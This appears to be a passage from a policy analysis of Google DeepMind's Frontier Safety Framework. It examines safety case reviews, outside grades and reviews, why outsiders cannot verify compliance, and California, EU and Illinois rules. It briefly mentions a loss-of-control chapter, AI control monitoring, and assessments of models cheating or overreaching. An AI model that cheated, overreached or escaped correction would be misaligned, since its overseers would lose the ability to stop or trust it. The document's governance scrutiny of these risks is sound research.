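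Google assessed Argon against the CCLs and the TCL in a chapter on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The chapter also includes a broader assessment of that danger, a separate account of its key assumptions, and an alignment assessment that covers cheating and overreach. Elsewhere in the report, Google covers monitoring and prevention under the heading of AI control. Together, these sections provide a wider range of evidence than the stealth and situational awareness scores Google relied on for Gemini 3 Pro.

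No heading in these parts of the report, or in the misuse chapters, mentions an internal review or its date. The date matters because, if Argon had reached the TCL, the governance function had to accept the risk before the first high-risk use inside Google, and that use may have come well before the partner release in September.

A lower cost could also bring a later model closer to the automation threshold. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 18 November 2026) presents another Gemini model as offering frontier-level intelligence for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. If one model could do a research team's work but at three times the team's cost, an equally capable model at a third of the price would reach automation level 1. Yet Google decides whether to reassess later versions of a model based on new capabilities or better performance, not on price.

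## Outside assessments and legal checks

Several outsiders have assessed the Framework based on its text and what Google discloses about its models. A good grade on that evidence means the rules look sound on paper, but it gives little indication of whether Google follows them.

### Grades and reviews of the text

A panel of experts gave Google DeepMind a C for its safety framework in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic received a B- and OpenAI a C+. Google DeepMind had received a C+ in the December 2025 edition.

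The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. The panel could therefore read version 3.1, but not the report on Gemini 4. The experts each decided how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. On its scale, a C means a basic framework that "lacks clear thresholds or governance detail". The drop since December is small, and a new member had joined the panel, so the drop doesn't prove that the experts thought version 3.1 was worse than version 3.0.

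The expert panel received evidence describing the safety case review, but it graded the framework as a whole and did not grade the review separately. Its main complaint, which does bear on the review, was that it could not tell who at Google has the power to stop a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI are more specific. At Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision and a named officer approves deployments. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Google names no decision-maker, and its Framework mentions neither an audit nor a board committee that oversees these risks.

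When the Future of Life Institute asked companies how far they had put their frameworks into practice, Google gave the most confident answer, "fully implemented". Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI said the work was in progress. But Google was referring to measures "required by the policy and the risks we have detected", and it supported its answer with links to version 3.1 and the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had not found to be at a CCL. Google's answer could be true even if no model had ever required a safety case review. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify such claims and must assume official reports are truthful.

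METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It read the texts, including version 3.0 of Google's Framework, and recorded which of nine elements each contained, but gave no grades. Google's policy and those of five other companies have all nine, but the presence of an element is little evidence of its strength. For example, METR lists Google among the companies with conditions for halting development, whereas the Future of Life Institute found no commitment to pause in the same version.

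*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI researcher who stresses that the views are personal, is more positive. It calls the new version "a meaningful improvement" and recommends that other companies consider thresholds like the TCLs, because they bring risks under control before the risks become severe. This is compatible with the panel's C, since the review compares version 3.1 with its predecessor and the panel applied an absolute standard.

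The researcher and the panel largely agree on governance. The researcher calls the new governance section thin because Google does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may also involve outsiders "as needed", but it does not say when or what they would see. The missing rule on disagreement is probably the most serious of these gaps for the safety case review. If the safety team thinks a case is inadequate and the product team wants to launch, the outcome depends on who sits on the governance body and whom they answer to.

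Trackers of AI companies don't settle the question either. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed two by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org. The first had last been updated on 15 September 2025 and the second on 1 September, both before version 3.0 of the framework came out. The nonprofit SaferAI had updated its ratings in July 2026, but it rates companies' published frameworks, so a high score would not show that Google had held a review before a particular launch.

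### Why outsiders cannot check compliance

The main criticism of the promise can be set out as an argument:

1. Google sets the thresholds that trigger a review.
2. Google decides whether a model has reached one.
3. Google's staff write the safety case.
4. A body inside Google decides whether the case is good enough.
5. Google does not have to publish the case, or even say that one exists.
6. So outsiders cannot tell whether Google has kept the promise.

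The secrecy in step 5 makes compliance unverifiable. The first four steps describe a conflict of interest, which is a reason to worry about the quality of the decision but would not by itself prevent anyone from checking it. Companies also prepare their own financial accounts, but they publish them and an outside auditor examines them.

Google could issue the same kind of model card whether or not anyone had written a safety case before the launch. A council might read a long safety case for one model, reject it and approve a stronger version a month later, while an equally dangerous model launched without one. If both cards gave the same test results and listed the same safeguards, an outsider who read them couldn't tell which launch had broken the rule.

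In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently violating commitments to governments that were separate from its promise of safety case reviews. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, Google had pledged to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations, with exceptions for sensitive information. Google later published a card, which an AI governance expert criticised as meager, according to Fortune. The company said it would issue a fuller report "once per model family".

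Journalists could catch that lapse because anyone could see that the card was missing. They would have no such visible sign if Google skipped a safety case review.

Google can choose to reveal that a safety case review took place, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and an employee could reveal that one did not. In both cases, outsiders depend on someone inside the company to tell them.

### What Google could reply

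On its website, Google DeepMind offers the "full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" in its safety reports, with summaries in the model cards. These help outsiders judge whether Google was right to place a model below a CCL, and they would make it embarrassing for Google to ignore an obviously dangerous result. They are much less useful for checking what happened after a model reached a CCL. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of safety documents from four companies that includes those for Gemini 3 Pro, sets a useful test, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader gets only a summary of the company's judgement.

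The published record also has smaller gaps. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and before release, and that the model card did not mention them. Such changes may well be harmless. Google gives this kind of detail in its full reports, but it regarded Gemini 3 Pro, not 3.1 Pro, as its last "new" flagship under the Framework.

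Outside testers also scrutinize the models, but they don't rule on the safety case. The contents list of Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes independent external testing in the overview and the CBRN chapter. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google gave external testers a version without the runtime safeguards relevant to their field, which makes it easier to find dangerous abilities. Google pays for some of this work, publishes only high-level summaries of the findings and has the final say over the summaries' content.

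Google could name its testers, as was suggested in the discussion of Gemini 3 on Zvi's blog. This would take little effort and would help, because the testers could then confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer.

Confidentiality is Google's best reason for not publishing a whole safety case. A good one for CBRN would explain which steps of an attack the model helps with and where the safeguards are weakest, and both would be useful to an attacker. But confidentiality doesn't justify withholding whether a case exists, when it was reviewed or which council reviewed it, because those facts wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

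A company can also have a secret document checked without publishing it. Anthropic has committed to an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the main procedures in its own policy. The reviewers don't have to agree with the company's conclusions about risk. A similar review at Google could establish whether a safety case existed and whether the right body had approved it in time.

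Google could also argue that the science of risk assessment is too immature for stricter rules. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". That is a fair reason not to promise to keep the chance of disaster below an exact figure, which would look more reliable than it was. But when estimates are uncertain, the decision depends more on the judgement of the people who approve the launch, so it matters more who they are and whether they can block it.

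### California's SB 53

A regulator may be able to get information that the public cannot. SB 53, a California law from September 2025, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, as METR quotes the statute. A company that breaks its own published rules may therefore also be breaking the law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their legal duties, but the GovAI researcher notes that Google appears not to have done so. If that is right, the Framework, which includes the promise of safety case reviews, is the document Google must comply with.

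SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law does not require a safety case. Its requirement is close to version 3.0's rule on large-scale internal deployment. The law lets the company choose its approach, so the switch to "high-risk" deployments in version 3.1 is not obviously a breach.

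The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This is more precise than Google's "severe harm". The legal duty may also cover less than the Framework does, since Google's rules on harmful manipulation, for instance, could concern damage that doesn't come from any single incident.

As enacted, SB 53 allows only California's Attorney General to seek its penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That sum is trivial for Google, so the lawsuit and the publicity would probably deter it more than the penalty itself. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An answer such as "fully implemented" therefore carries some legal risk if it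 is wrong.

How much the Attorney General could enforce depends on what went wrong:

| What Google did | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Found that a model had reached the cyber CCL and launched it without a safety case | A clear failure to follow the Framework |
| Wrote a weak safety case, which the governance function approved | Hard to challenge, because the Framework leaves the judgement to that body |
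| Could not rule out that a model had reached the CCL, and launched it without a safety case | Disputed, because the Framework requires a safety case only for a model that has "reached" a CCL |

The law can make the procedure enforceable, but it does little to ensure that the decision is a good one. Google can also change the procedure without anyone's permission, although SB 53 requires it to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Google could therefore lawfully weaken the promise before a difficult launch.

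Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send it regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries could alert officials to a dangerous internal deployment, but they need not include the safety case.

Employees may be a better source. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report violations of the Act to the authorities, and it requires an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. A covered employee who knew that a review had never happened would have a protected way to report it. The Future of Life Institute found no reporting mechanism in the Framework, although Google shared its internal whistleblowing policy with the institute.

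### The EU's Code of Practice

Google has signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, a binding law that the European Commission can enforce with fines.

Under the Code, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's safety, with their reasons for going ahead. They must also keep records of important risk decisions for at least ten years and produce them on request. This largely solves the problem of secrecy, at least for officials. The AI Office could ask Google for its record of the decision on Gemini 4 Argon and check whether a safety case existed before the first partner had access.

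The Code is also stricter than the Framework about assigning responsibilities. It requires companies to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level, assign someone to check that the process works, and appoint a committee or other independent body to oversee it. Google's public text does not include these roles, but this does not prove a breach, because Google may have described them in documents for the AI Office.

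Even so, the Code does not turn Google's promise into an EU rule. The Commission would ask whether Google had met its duties under the AI Act, and Google might meet them without producing what it calls a safety case. Skipping a review would be useful evidence against Google, but probably not itself a violation. Internal use is even harder to police because the Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, so a model that never leaves Google may fall outside them.

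Illinois has gone further on independent checks with SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute lists among state laws in force or due to take effect. The law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to examine their compliance, including with their own frameworks. These audits could cover whether Google held the safety case reviews it promised.
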